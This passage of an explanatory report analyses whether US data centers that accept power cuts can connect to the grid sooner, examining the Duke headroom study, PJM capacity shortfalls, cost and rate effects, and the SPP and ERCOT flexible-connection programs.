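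Tyler Norris, the lead author, was a doctoral student at Duke when the study came out in February 2025. According to Harder, he is now head of advanced energy market innovation at Google, a founder of the alliance. The study predates the alliance by 19 months, and it uses public federal data, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the calculation.

### How the Duke study searched for spare capacity

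Norris and colleagues used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand equal in their areas and together account for about 95% of US peak demand. They set each area's summer and winter demand ceilings at the highest demand recorded in that season over the nine years, reasoning that planners had prepared the system to serve at least that much.

The researchers then added a new load that draws the same power every hour, and cut it back whenever total demand would have passed the ceiling. This is the curtailment formula from the earlier example, with a region's record peak in place of the local grid's capacity. But they worked backward, fixing the average curtailment rate over the nine years and having a computer adjust the size of the new load until it produced that rate.

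The researchers call the answer "curtailment-enabled headroom." The table gives the national totals, with hours and durations averaged across the 22 areas.

| Curtailment rate | Room for new load | Hours a year with any cut | Hours a year with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
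| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

Each additional gigawatt of new load is harder to accommodate than the one before. Raising the new load by two-thirds, from 76 to 126 GW, increases the energy that must be curtailed more than sixfold.

Across the 22 areas, average demand was 53% of peak demand, which may be the source of Sivaram's statement that the grid is "only 50% utilized." Areas with steadier demand in their busiest season tended to have less room for new demand. At the 0.5% rate, the largest amounts were 18 GW in PJM, 15 GW in MISO (the grid operator for much of the Midwest), and 10 GW each in ERCOT and SPP.

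### "Just 25%" is an average

Nvidia's 25% is the average depth of the cuts. A curtailment rate of 0.5% equals 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, which averages about 25% when spread over 177 hours of cuts. The deepest cut in the study is 100%, because existing customers already use everything below the ceiling in the hour of record demand.

If data centers could never cut more than 25%, the grid would have no room for them under the same method, because the remaining 75% of their load would push the total over the ceiling in the record hour. A site that can halve its power use could make the required cuts in 155 of the 177 hours. In the other 22, it would need batteries or generators, or would have to switch off most of its computers. These cuts are more demanding than "moderately flexible" suggests. In Johnson and colleagues' national model, most regions likewise required cuts of more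 than 90% in the worst hour.

The cuts would also be frequent. At 2.1 hours each, 177 hours amounts to roughly 80 cuts a year. Brancucci and colleagues found only a handful at each of their PJM sites, mainly because they usually added one 500 MW data center at a time. The first flexible data centers in a region can expect fewer cuts than the ones that take the last of the spare grid capacity.

### Lines and locations

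The Duke study doesn't model power lines. It treats each balancing authority as a single point, which assumes that spare power anywhere in PJM can reach a data center anywhere else in PJM. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that a data center could overload nearby lines even if it keeps regional demand below its peak. They write that, for this and other reasons, readers can't take the results as an accurate estimate of how much load the system could add.

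Brancucci and colleagues' study of six sites on a real PJM network suggests how much this omission matters. They found no transmission shortfall at two sites, both at major substations with 500-kilovolt lines and close to large power plants. At the other four, line limits didn't rule out a flexible connection, but they added separate hours when the site had to cut its draw. The Duke totals exclude those hours.

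Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research also pointed out, Latitude Media reported, that adding or removing a large load can redirect power flows across PJM and require upgrades far from the site. Brancucci and colleagues modeled one utility's territory and its ties to neighboring systems, so their results would not include an overload two states away.

The national total also depends on developers building where the grid has room. The 98 GW includes 0.9 GW at Portland General Electric in Oregon, which a company that wants to build in Virginia can't use. PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak by 2030, far more than the 18 GW that the Duke study found there at the 0.5% rate. Developers currently choose a site and then wait for the utility to find out whether the grid can handle it. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes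 a *Nature Communications* paper that proposes combining flexible power use with better choices of location. Unless something steers developers to the available capacity, some of the 98 GW will go unused because few of them want to build there.

### Running existing plants harder

Average use in the 22 areas is about 390 GW, or 53% of peak demand. Another 98 GW of nearly constant load would raise average use by a quarter, and existing power plants would have to generate the extra electricity.

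There is some evidence that flexible data centers could free grid capacity. NASEO's *Data Center and Large Load Flexibility to Meet Energy Demand Growth* (2025), a set of webinar slides from the association of state energy officials, includes a talk by Norris. According to the talk, the country's most efficient type of gas plant produced 57% of its maximum output in 2022, and even new plants of this type averaged only 64%.

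But plants need maintenance, and operators schedule much of it for spring and fall. The Duke study applies the summer ceiling to April, May, September and October, so it assumes that as much generation is available on a mild day in April as on the hottest day in July. If data centers drew nearly full power all year, operators would have fewer weeks to safely take a large plant out of service. Norris and colleagues also left out how long plants take to start and how quickly they can change their output.

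Shortages can also occur outside the hours of highest demand, and Norris and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as wind and solar power grow. A grid with many solar farms might meet record demand on a July afternoon but run short on a winter evening when demand is well below the record. A data center that cut its power use based only on total demand would then do so in the wrong hours.

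### Past demand as a guide to the future

The 0.5% rate is an average over nine years of weather, and a year with a severe heat wave or cold snap would bring more cuts. A data center's lenders will care about the worst year, as will the planner who sets the cap on curtailment hours.

The power system on which these ceilings are based is also changing. Brancucci and colleagues' model for PJM includes about 20 GW of plant retirements by 2030, more than the 18 GW of room in the Duke study. New plants will replace some of this capacity. Data centers that connect with firm service also raise the peak and use up room that flexible ones could have used.

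Norris and colleagues reply with two reasons their estimate may be too low. First, planners hold reserves above the highest demand they expect, so the grid should be able to serve more than its record peak. That is true on paper, but the reserves are meant for breakdowns, and a grid operator that used them for data centers would take more risk. Second, the researchers assumed that each data center always draws its maximum. Norris's webinar slides list outside estimates of actual use between 50% and 80% of capacity, which would mean smaller cuts for the same number of megawatts connected. The second reason is stronger, although AI training can keep a site close to its maximum for months.

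The slides also cite the International Energy Agency, which found that current power systems could absorb all new data centers through 2035 if those data centers were flexible 0.1 to 1% of the time. Norris believes the agency used national demand totals. If so, its estimate doesn't account even for limits on moving power between regions, and it gives little reassurance that power lines could carry the added load.

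Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and say the potential deserves more research "even if overstated." The study is useful as such an estimate because it shows that tens of gigawatts of generating capacity built to meet the country's peak demand sit idle in most hours. How many data centers could use that capacity depends on local lines and plants that the study did not model.

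### Cutting all at once

The estimate also assumes that every data center in a region responds to the same event. If PJM had 18 GW of flexible load and other customers' demand again reached its record high, all 18 GW would have to come off the grid. If a tenth of that load failed to respond, demand would exceed the ceiling by 1.8 GW. For comparison, Google's contracts with five utilities cover up to 1 GW, spread over several regions.

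Norris and colleagues warn that large loads dropping quickly could disrupt voltage where the grid is weak, as happened in Virginia when data centers disconnected themselves. If data centers respond slowly, the grid operator needs more reserves to cover the gap until they do.

Latitude Media reports that PJM's market monitor, among others, doubts that data centers will cut power voluntarily, because computing earns much more than any grid payment or penalty. Brancucci and colleagues answer that developers must choose between a flexible connection and years of waiting, and that avoiding the wait justifies buying even expensive batteries. This explains why a developer would sign the contract, but once the site is running, the operator's reason to comply has to come from the contract's penalties and breakers.

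### How many years a flexible connection saves

Brancucci and colleagues conclude that a flexible data center in PJM could reach full power three to five years sooner. They simulated the curtailment hours, but the years saved are the difference between the two years they assumed for building the site and the five to seven they assumed for major transmission upgrades.

The estimate of five to seven years for upgrades comes from conversations with utilities and developers around the country, who reported anything from two to ten. A flexible connection could save eight years where upgrades take ten, but it saves nothing where they take two. EPRI (2026) was more cautious when it presented its flexibility classes to PJM in April, saying only that flexibility "may enable a practical pathway" to faster connections.

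Brancucci and colleagues assumed that PJM had no generating capacity to spare, so the developer would also have to find enough for the firm part of its load. They estimated that a 500 MW data center could buy only 158 MW of accredited capacity from other sites within two years, most of it solar. PJM credits a plant only with the output it expects when the risk of a shortage is highest. For solar, that is about 6% of rated output, so a developer would need 2,000 MW of solar farms to get credit for 118 MW.

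They calculated the cheapest equipment for two sites. The site with more room on the lines could have 326 MW of firm service, but the developer had to install 202 MW of gas generators to back it with enough capacity. The other site had room for only 154 MW of firm service, which could be backed with purchased capacity. It needed roughly 150 MW of four-hour batteries and 50 to 60 MW of gas generation for the hours when it had to draw less power from the grid. Both sites could also slow up to a quarter of their computing.

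These flexible data centers would use the existing lines much better than inflexible ones would. But in PJM, at least, connecting them faster also relies on new solar farms, batteries and gas generators.

### Why flexibility doesn't replace missing power plants

Muthiah and Parmar (2026) write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that new customers in regions short of supply increasingly have to bring either power or flexibility. Flexibility can only partly replace new power. A data center that gives up 1% of its energy still needs power plants to produce the other 99%. If only part of the site is flexible, the rest also adds to the peak.

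Brancucci and colleagues estimated the effect for PJM in 2030 by modeling the cheapest mix of new plants to serve additional data centers. With firm service, the mix included 2.17 GW of capacity for every gigawatt of data centers. The total is that high partly because wind and solar farms run well below their rated output, and batteries only store power. When 20% of the new load was non-firm, the mix included 273 MW less per gigawatt of data centers, or about 13%. Most of the avoided capacity was batteries, which makes sense because flexible load can also get the grid through a shortage of several hours. Most of the new gas plants were still necessary.

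PJM is already short of capacity. It holds auctions in which power plants and demand response providers promise to be available in a future year. In July, PJM (2026) announced that the auction for 2028/29 had secured 138,318 MW of accredited capacity. Utilities that arrange their own supply brought the total to 149,182 MW, still 6,831 MW below the amount PJM needs to keep shortages to one every ten years. New plants and expansions of existing ones contributed only 525 MW.

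According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the region will have a reserve margin of 14.7%, below its 20% target. This auction and the previous one, which fell short by 6,516 MW, are the first in which PJM as a whole has missed its requirement. PJM says it may still be able to serve customers in 2028/29, but it would have to operate with thinner reserves and more risk.

In theory, flexible data centers could close this gap. PJM's requirement works out to 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, so the forecast would have to fall by about 7,300 MW. That is roughly a 200 MW cut at each of 36 sites like the 300 MW data center in the earlier example.

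But only data centers that are already in the forecast can reduce the shortfall, by switching from firm to non-firm service. A new data center that cuts its power use to zero at the peak only avoids making the shortfall worse. PJM also has to avoid counting the same cut twice. Demand response already makes up about 5% of the capacity PJM secured for 2028/29, and a data center that has sold its flexibility in the auction can't offer the same megawatts again in return for a connection.

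The size of the shortage depends on how many data centers PJM expects. PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to address it. In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. PJM needs less new supply than the July auction suggested if those forecasts are right. But if they are too low, there won't be enough power plants to supply new data centers with firm service, and PJM will have to call on its flexible customers to cut their power use more often.

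## Who gains and who pays

A developer will accept power cuts only if connecting early is worth more than the cuts cost. Other customers gain only if the data center pays more than it adds to the cost of the grid.

### What two extra years are worth

The 300 MW data center in the earlier example has to forgo 0.46% of the energy it could use in a year. We assume that 250 MW of its power runs computers and the rest runs cooling and other equipment. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) gives yearly revenue per megawatt of computing from disclosed contracts. It ranges from $9.7 million in a deal between the cloud company IREN and Microsoft to $20–25 million in recent Nebius deals.

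At the IREN rate, the site would earn about $2.4 billion a year. Losing all the computing in the curtailed hours would reduce that by about $11 million. Opening two years sooner would bring in $4.9 billion, about 440 times the annual loss. The ratio is the same at any price for computing, because both amounts change in proportion to the price.

But most of that revenue goes to costs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt to own and run. At the IREN rate, the site would make a profit of about $300 million a year. Idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, so almost all of the lost $11 million would come out of profit, reducing it by nearly 4%.

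A two-year delay may only postpone the profit. If the site would run for 15 years whenever it opened, and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, the delay costs about $400 million in today's money. Four years of lost computing would cost at most $44 million. The site also needs about 125 MW of batteries or generators for the deepest cuts, which would cost about $190 million at an assumed $1.5 million per megawatt. The developer would still gain from connecting early, but by about $170 million rather than billions.

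The gain is much larger at higher prices. If a price of $20 million per megawatt lasted for 15 years, the same delay would cost $3.8 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that large blocks of computing available soon can rent for up to $50 million per megawatt a year, so the early years may be worth far more than later ones. SemiAnalysis earlier claimed that opening a 400 MW data center six months sooner is "worth billions", but it was counting revenue before costs, which would be $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion at the $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year it used.

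### Why some developers still want firm power

Developers often borrow money to build data centers for a tenant, and both the tenant and the lender have to accept the terms of the grid connection. According to Data Center Frontier's *Power Takes Center Stage in the AI Infrastructure Race*, capital markets still require signed tenants before major projects go ahead. A tenant that serves live users may refuse a site where the utility can order deep cuts in power use, especially if it can rent one with firm power elsewhere. A tenant with a lot of training or batch work has more reason to accept.

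There is little public evidence that lenders reject interruptible power outright, but their other requirements suggest why they might. The law firm BCLP writes that lenders increasingly want a connection date they can rely on. A conditional connection gives them an earlier date for the first power but may leave it unclear when the site can stop cutting its power use. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that if another company owns the site's power equipment, the project's ability to borrow may depend on the contract with that company as much as on a lease.

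Lenders also have to plan for bad years. In the earlier example of two flexible sites behind one bottleneck, the newer site lost 3.1% of its energy when its power was cut first. At the IREN rate, losing that much would cost a 300 MW site about $75 million a year, a quarter of its profit.

### The Brattle estimate

Much of the cost of a power system is fixed. If a new customer pays more than it adds to costs, the utility can use the difference to lower everyone's rates. Sivaram supports this argument with an estimate from the consulting firm Brattle that "each 10 percent gain in utilization lowers rates by about 3.4 percent."

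The figure comes from a single scenario in *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026). The paper models a hypothetical utility with a peak demand of 3,000 MW and adds 1,000 MW of new load, half from a large customer such as a data center and half from smaller loads such as electric cars and heat pumps. It compares a utility that builds new equipment for nearly all of this load with one that avoids much of the construction.

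| | No new load | New load, little flexibility | New load, more flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization of power plants | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average rate per kilowatt-hour | 14.0 cents | 14.2 cents | 13.5 cents |
| Utility's annual earnings | $317 million | $435 million | $390 million |

Utilization rises by 10 percentage points, almost a quarter above its starting level. Hledik and colleagues did not find that every gain in utilization lowers rates by 3.4%. In the middle column, utilization rises slightly, but rates rise too because the new equipment costs more than the new customers pay.

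The lower rates also come partly from equipment in homes and businesses, not only from flexible data centers. Hledik and colleagues assumed that half of the 500 MW large load would need no new infrastructure, because it could cut its use at the peak or supply its own power. They then added 500 MW of batteries, controlled car charging, efficiency measures and similar resources, at a net cost to the utility of $50 per kilowatt per year.

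Brattle Group says that the nonprofit GridLab and the Utilize Coalition commissioned the study. The coalition's members include Google and Verrus, which also belong to the alliance. Hledik and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits and call it a proof of concept. Rates fell under all seven other sets of assumptions they tested, by as much as 11% in an extreme case where the new load needed no new infrastructure.

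A utility might be reluctant because it earns less with flexibility than it would by building. The table shows a difference of $45 million a year, even though shareholders in the model keep 10% of the savings from the smaller resources.

### When rates rise anyway

In a simpler example from the same study, new customers pay a utility $450 million a year. Serving them costs $500 million without flexibility, so the utility raises everyone's rates by about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover the gap. With flexibility, serving them costs $350 million, plus $30 million for the flexibility. The utility has $70 million left over and can lower rates by about 0.4 cents.

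That saving disappears if the utility builds the upgrades anyway. It would then spend $500 million on service and $30 million on flexibility, and rates would rise more than they would have without flexibility. This could happen with a temporary conditional connection once the upgrades are finished, although other customers would have benefited in the meantime.

Higher fuel or capacity prices could also cancel the saving if they added 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Flexible data centers still use power in nearly every hour, so they add to demand for fuel, but Hledik and colleagues left changes in natural gas prices out of their model. They also warn that capacity prices may stay high where demand grows much faster than supply, and give PJM as an example.

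Their national estimate, that customers could save $110 billion to $170 billion over ten years, may not apply to much of PJM. Utility Dive says those savings would go to customers of vertically integrated utilities, which own both power plants and wires. Many utilities in PJM own only the wires and buy power in the market. They could still lower their local distribution charges, but a data center on high-voltage lines might not help much. In the Brattle model, such a customer pays nothing toward distribution, which makes up 40% of the utility's costs.

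Average rates can also fall while household rates rise. Regulators divide costs among classes of customers, and a data center may negotiate a special rate. If the new customers in the example got a 20% discount, they would pay $360 million, turning the $70 million surplus into a $20 million shortfall that households would probably help cover.

The historical evidence is mixed. Hledik and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 24 states where demand grew and inflation-adjusted rates fell between 2019 and 2024. But most of that period came before the current wave of data centers and PJM's capacity shortage. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy concludes that growth can raise or lower prices, depending on the power supply, how rates are designed and how costs are divided.

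### Should a flexible customer pay less?

The 300 MW data center draws only 100 MW from the grid when total demand peaks. The site pays for 100 MW of transmission if the utility charges by use during that peak, but for 300 MW if it charges by the site's highest draw at any time. At a hypothetical price of $60,000 per megawatt per year, the site would pay $6 million a year under the first method and $18 million under the second. If it pays the lower amount, other customers have to cover the $12 million difference.

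The case for the lower charge is that planners didn't have to build for the other 200 MW. The case against it is that the site uses the shared lines all year, and that utilities also spend money on lines for reasons unrelated to peak demand, such as replacing old equipment.

Judging by the Brattle model, the discount should differ by type of cost. Hledik and colleagues assumed that each megawatt of their smaller flexible resources would avoid the need for 0.9 MW of power plant capacity but only 0.25 MW of transmission, because peak growth doesn't drive most transmission spending. If the same proportions applied to the data center, its 200 MW of flexibility would justify a credit for 180 MW of power plants and 50 MW of transmission. A site behind a known bottleneck might avoid more transmission, which the utility could check in the connection study.

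A discount also has to depend on whether the data center cuts its power at the peak. Silverman, the former counsel to New Jersey's utility board, expects consumers to save a lot if flexibility is effective, but PJM's market monitor doubts that data centers will cut their power voluntarily. If the utility gives the discount in advance and the site doesn't respond at the peak, other customers will have paid for a saving they never received.

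Utilities also need protection against data centers that never open or that close early. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study for Bloomberg Philanthropies, found better evidence for financial commitments, such as deposits and minimum bills, than for rules that require projects to be well advanced. After Ohio Power introduced special terms for large loads, the requests in its pipeline fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. A flexible customer may reasonably ask for a smaller minimum bill, but only if the utility has built less for it.

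### Customers already in the queue

A faster connection for a data center can delay another customer. Suppose a factory that needs 80 MW at all times applied before the data center. If the utility gives the data center the 100 MW of spare firm capacity, the factory has to wait for an upgrade.

The utility could avoid this by reserving 80 MW for the factory. The data center would then keep only 20 MW of firm service and have to cut 280 MW at the peak instead of 200 MW. It could still open early, but it would have to buy more backup or stop more of its computing. This seems fairer than making the factory wait, because the data center would bear the burden of its early start.

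Giving flexible projects priority in the study process is harder to justify. If engineers study them first, a factory can wait longer even when the data center uses none of the capacity the factory needs. The best argument for priority is that a flexible project may need fewer upgrades, which would leave more money and equipment for others. That argument is weak when the flexible arrangement is temporary, because the utility still has to build the upgrades.

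Faster connections for flexible customers also favor companies with money. A rich developer can buy batteries, but a factory may have no affordable way to interrupt its process. The ordinary queue already favors wealthier companies. Advisor Perspectives (2026) quotes Carson Kearl, an analyst at the research firm Enverus, as saying that most utilities won't study a project without a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the developer doesn't.

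### Pollution from backup generators

Many data centers have diesel generators for backup power, so using them during a cut may require little new equipment. But they emit nitrogen oxides and fine soot close to the ground. If the example site covered 125 MW of its cut with 2.5 MW diesel engines, it would need to run 50 of them at once.

Even if generators replaced all 12,000 MWh of curtailed energy, they would supply less than half a percent of the site's electricity over a year. But the timing is bad for people nearby, because many cuts would come on hot afternoons, when air quality is often already poor. Several data centers in the same area might also start their generators at the same time.

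A connection rule could leave this problem to environmental regulators, as the alliance's technology-neutral approach does. That works only if the utility and the regulator coordinate. If a site's air permit allows 50 hours of generator use a year and its grid contract requires up to 150 hours of cuts, the operator could have to violate one of them. The utility should therefore count only the generator hours the permit allows. A state could also give more credit to batteries and reduced computing, but that would sacrifice some of the neutrality the alliance wants.

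### Do off-grid data centers raise costs for everyone?

Some developers avoid the grid by generating their own power. Sivaram argues that this makes AI more expensive and "inevitably" raises costs for everyone else by increasing competition for equipment. He also counts the lost utility revenue as a cost to other customers, but he cites no source for either effect.

The first part of the claim has good support. Modo Energy estimates that power from on-site gas engines costs $125 per megawatt-hour, compared with $66 from the grid. At full load, the 300 MW site would pay about $155 million more a year for on-site power, or 14 times the value of the computing it would lose under the conditional connection. Developers may still pay the extra cost, because it is only about 2 to 6% of revenue at the contract prices Modo Energy examined.

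Off-grid developers may also compete with utilities for equipment. According to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, one developer that couldn't get enough conventional turbines placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product. Another bought engines from a company that usually supplies cruise ships. These purchases show that turbines are scarce, but also that some off-grid developers use equipment a utility probably wouldn't have bought.

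A data center on the grid also needs power plants, though it may need fewer because grid customers share reserves, while an isolated site needs its own spares. A flexible data center on the grid may also buy its own generators. Going off the grid therefore probably increases demand for turbines, but by less than the number of turbines at the site.

The argument about lost customers does not hold everywhere. A data center's payments hold down rates only if they exceed the cost of serving it. In the Brattle scenario without extra flexibility, the new customers raised everyone's rates by 1.4%, so existing customers would have been better off without them. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong. Sivaram's argument is strongest where the grid has spare capacity and the data center would actually have been flexible.

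The environmental case against off-grid gas is stronger. BloombergNEF estimates that if developers build and run every gas plant announced for US data center sites, the plants will add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Developers will probably cancel some of them, but BloombergNEF warns that plants meant to be temporary may keep running after the sites connect to the grid, because the owners have already paid for them.

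Members of the alliance are also turning to on-site power. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Google is deploying 930 MW of on-site gas generation, though it describes Google as historically the most reluctant to do so. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028, more than half of the data centers opening each year will use on-site power.

On-site power doesn't always save time. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that New Mexico blocked a pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, which may now miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. A developer facing such delays has more reason to accept a conditional grid connection.

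### Public opinion and the ratepayer pledge

On the day the alliance launched, the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute released a poll on data centers and the environment. Harder reports that 84% of Americans were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. Most Democrats (79%) and Republicans (76%) supported making developers pay for the grid upgrades they need.

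Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports on a poll of 3,424 adults with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The interviews took place in July, so the results don't measure reactions to the alliance. Most people supported limiting the number of new data centers, although half expected the centers to bring at least some benefit for jobs and technology. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that a separate Pew Research Center survey also found that opinion had worsened since January, but that many people were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

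These attitudes could make a discount for flexible data centers hard to defend, even where it is fair. Voters who want developers to pay for grid upgrades may not give them credit for making an upgrade unnecessary.

The White House has responded with its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed in March 2026. The companies agreed to build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need and to pay for all the necessary grid upgrades. They also agreed to pay for the power and equipment even if they don't use them, and to offer their backup generators during shortages when possible.

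In July, 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 Republican governors joined Trump's ratepayer pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The pledge isn't binding, and enforcement falls mostly to the states. Jeff Dennis, head of the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that the new signatures matter because they bring in institutions that can give the pledge force. But he noted that utilities disagree about whether customers may buy their own power in the market, which is the pledge's main demand.

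A House committee voted 52–0 in July for a bill with similar aims, which would require state regulators to consider standards that make data centers pay for their own electricity and infrastructure, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, objected that the final version singled out data centers and left customers exposed to the costs of other large electricity users. New York went further in July and imposed the first statewide ban on AI data centers. In August the governor of Texas ordered audits of data centers seeking connections, a step that Advisor Perspectives described as effectively freezing the projects.

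The pledge is broadly compatible with a conditional connection. A flexible data center that needs no new transformer doesn't have to pay for one, but it still has to bring enough supply for the more than 99% of its energy that it continues to use. The promise to pay for unused power is less compatible, because the White House makes no exception for hours when the utility orders the cut. State regulators would have to decide whether the data center pays in those hours, and whether other customers benefit if the utility sells the power to someone else.

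## Connection programs for flexible loads in the central states, Texas and Santa Clara

Developers can accept power cuts in return for an earlier connection only if their grid operator or utility offers that option. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has offered it since FERC approved a non-firm service in June 2026. Texas has included a version in its new connection rules, and Silicon Valley Power, the municipal utility of Santa Clara, California, is testing the idea at one data center.

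### SPP's 90-day study

SPP requires its transmission customers to have enough generation to supply their load. According to Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*, this rule used to keep SPP from studying many requests because the applicants had no committed power supply. Since August 2025, SPP has been able to start the study while the customer is still looking for power.

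In January 2026, FERC approved a faster study process for SPP, called High Impact Large Load, in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026). The threshold is 50 MW, or 10 MW on lower-voltage lines, according to *The HILLs Have Ayes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wright & Talisman. SPP evaluates the load, transmission lines and power plants together within 90 days. To qualify, a project must bring new generation on or near its site or rely on existing or planned generation, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents municipal utilities.

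A 90-day study is 3 to 15 months shorter than the 6 to 18 months the American Transmission Company takes for planning and studies. A data center qualifies for the faster study by bringing its own power, so it doesn't have to cut its power use. FERC commissioner David Rosner praised the process for encouraging "bring-your-own-new-generation" projects and urged other transmission providers to take similar steps.

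In the same order, FERC approved SPP's companion process for the power plants that will serve these loads. Modo Energy's *HILLGA* describes it as a chance for plant developers to start operating sooner. Earlier operation could be worth more to a data center than the quick load study, because the ordinary queue for new plants is slow. But a plant developer can't use the process without a large customer as a partner, so it raises the same fairness question as faster connections for flexible data centers.

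### SPP's conditional service

SPP's option for flexible customers is Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, or CHILLS. SPP refiled its proposal for the service in February 2026, according to White & Case's *FERC approves SPP consolidated generator interconnection and transmission planning process*, and FERC approved it on 5 June.

A CHILLS customer uses spare transmission capacity while it waits for network upgrades or for new power plants to be fully operating. SPP can cut the service when the transmission system is constrained or in an emergency. The service therefore helps data centers delayed by a shortage of either transmission lines or power plants, but it only postpones the need to build them. The customer has up to seven years to acquire firm service. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that major upgrades in PJM could take equally long, and a customer whose upgrades took seven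 years would have no margin for delays.

Utility Dive's report on the approval mentions no yearly limit on the hours of power cuts, no minimum notice before a cut and no penalty for a site that keeps drawing power during one. If there is no yearly limit, a lender would have to rely on a forecast of how often SPP will need the capacity. The report also names no customers.

SPP is developing a third option, Price Adaptive Load, in which customers would cut their power use when prices are high. This would bring SPP closer to the approach in Texas, where much of the reduction in power use comes from customers responding to market prices.

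### Controllable loads in Texas

Texas is known for connecting power plants quickly and dealing with crowded lines afterward, through market prices and orders to reduce output. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) calls this approach a success for power plants but says it is not yet clear whether it will work for large loads.

Until 2022, each transmission company in Texas studied the large loads in its own area. The grid operator, ERCOT, then began to review customers who wanted to connect within two years, and in 2024 it worked to formalize this interim process, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). Engineers still studied projects one at a time, which became slow and repetitive as requests accumulated.

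ERCOT's new approach is to study many projects together. Its *PUCT Report* (2026) describes the first round, Batch Zero, as a study of how large loads would affect the whole system, limited to projects that are far enough along and have made sufficient commitments. Texas's utility commission approved the process in June 2026. The process covers projects of at least 75 MW, and ERCOT divides the available grid capacity among them, the American Public Power Association reports.

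A data center in the batch can become a Provisional Controllable Load Resource. According to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an unofficial guide to the rules, the customer gets firm service up to an agreed limit. It can draw more than that before new lines are built, but ERCOT can curtail the extra power. The 300 MW data center in the earlier example could take 100 MW of firm service and let ERCOT control the other 200 MW. Many early tariffs elsewhere don't allow this split.

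ERCOT makes these cuts with the software it uses to direct power plants. About every five minutes, the software calculates the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line, and ERCOT sends each plant a new output level. ERCOT also sends each controllable load a level, which serves as a changing limit on how much power it can draw. Sharma Frank traces this to a rule change in November 2024 that let ERCOT dispatch controllable loads, and charge them for energy, according to their location on the grid.

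Prices alone might not produce the cut. A data center that earns $1,000 from computing for every megawatt-hour it uses will keep running at prices that would make most factories stop. Preliminary notes from a February workshop, ERCOT (2026), suggest that planners saw this problem. The notes include a change to ensure that the software calls on these customers to cut power when a line is overloaded.

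Under the same notes, a customer would remain controllable until it meets "defined exit conditions," and planners would make sure that transmission is eventually built for it. The arrangement is therefore meant to be temporary, as in SPP, but its length depends on those conditions rather than a fixed number of years. A draft of the rules, ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026), also includes a section on additional commitments from these customers.

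How much time a customer saves will depend on the study. LLI Radar gives 31 August 2026 as the date for fixing the list of projects and 9 April 2027 for publishing each project's allocation in megawatts. A customer must then sign a connection agreement and make financial commitments to turn its allocation into firm service, or ERCOT drops its project. The data center audits the governor ordered in August could delay this schedule.

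The Texas rules were only partly settled by December 2026. Texas had approved rules for the first batch, and GovTech's *Texas Approves New ERCOT Process to Speed Data Center Grid Connections* reported that ERCOT would notify developers in that batch in August. According to Sharma Frank, ERCOT had also planned to release formal proposals in April for a broader framework for controllable loads. In September, Sivaram wrote that ERCOT was still finalizing rules to let data centers with controllable loads connect sooner, and it isn't clear whether it had finished by December.

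### What Senate Bill 6 requires of everyone

Texas law also requires cuts from large new customers, whether or not they want a faster connection. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers customers of at least 75 MW that connect after 2025. Before such a customer connects, its utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment for curtailing the site when ERCOT orders involuntary outages. The law exempts certain critical facilities.

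ERCOT ordered outages of this kind for days in February 2021. If they became necessary again, switching off a 300 MW data center would spare other customers 300 MW of outages. Earlier in an emergency, after using the other resources available in the market, ERCOT can have large customers run backup generators or use less grid power. The law also provides for a voluntary service in which ERCOT pays large customers to cut their power use when it expects an emergency.

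The duty to cut power use in an emergency gives a data center no reason to expect an earlier connection. Two 300 MW sites have the same duty even if only one has bought batteries. The duty also doesn't make a new power line unnecessary, because a local line can be overloaded on a mild day when Texas has plenty of power.

A controllable load can also be cut in those ordinary hours, and in return it gets power earlier. It can still be cut in emergencies. On a mild April day, ERCOT could lower the example site from 300 to 100 MW to protect a power line. In a statewide emergency, the site could lose the remaining 100 MW, even though that part of its service is firm.

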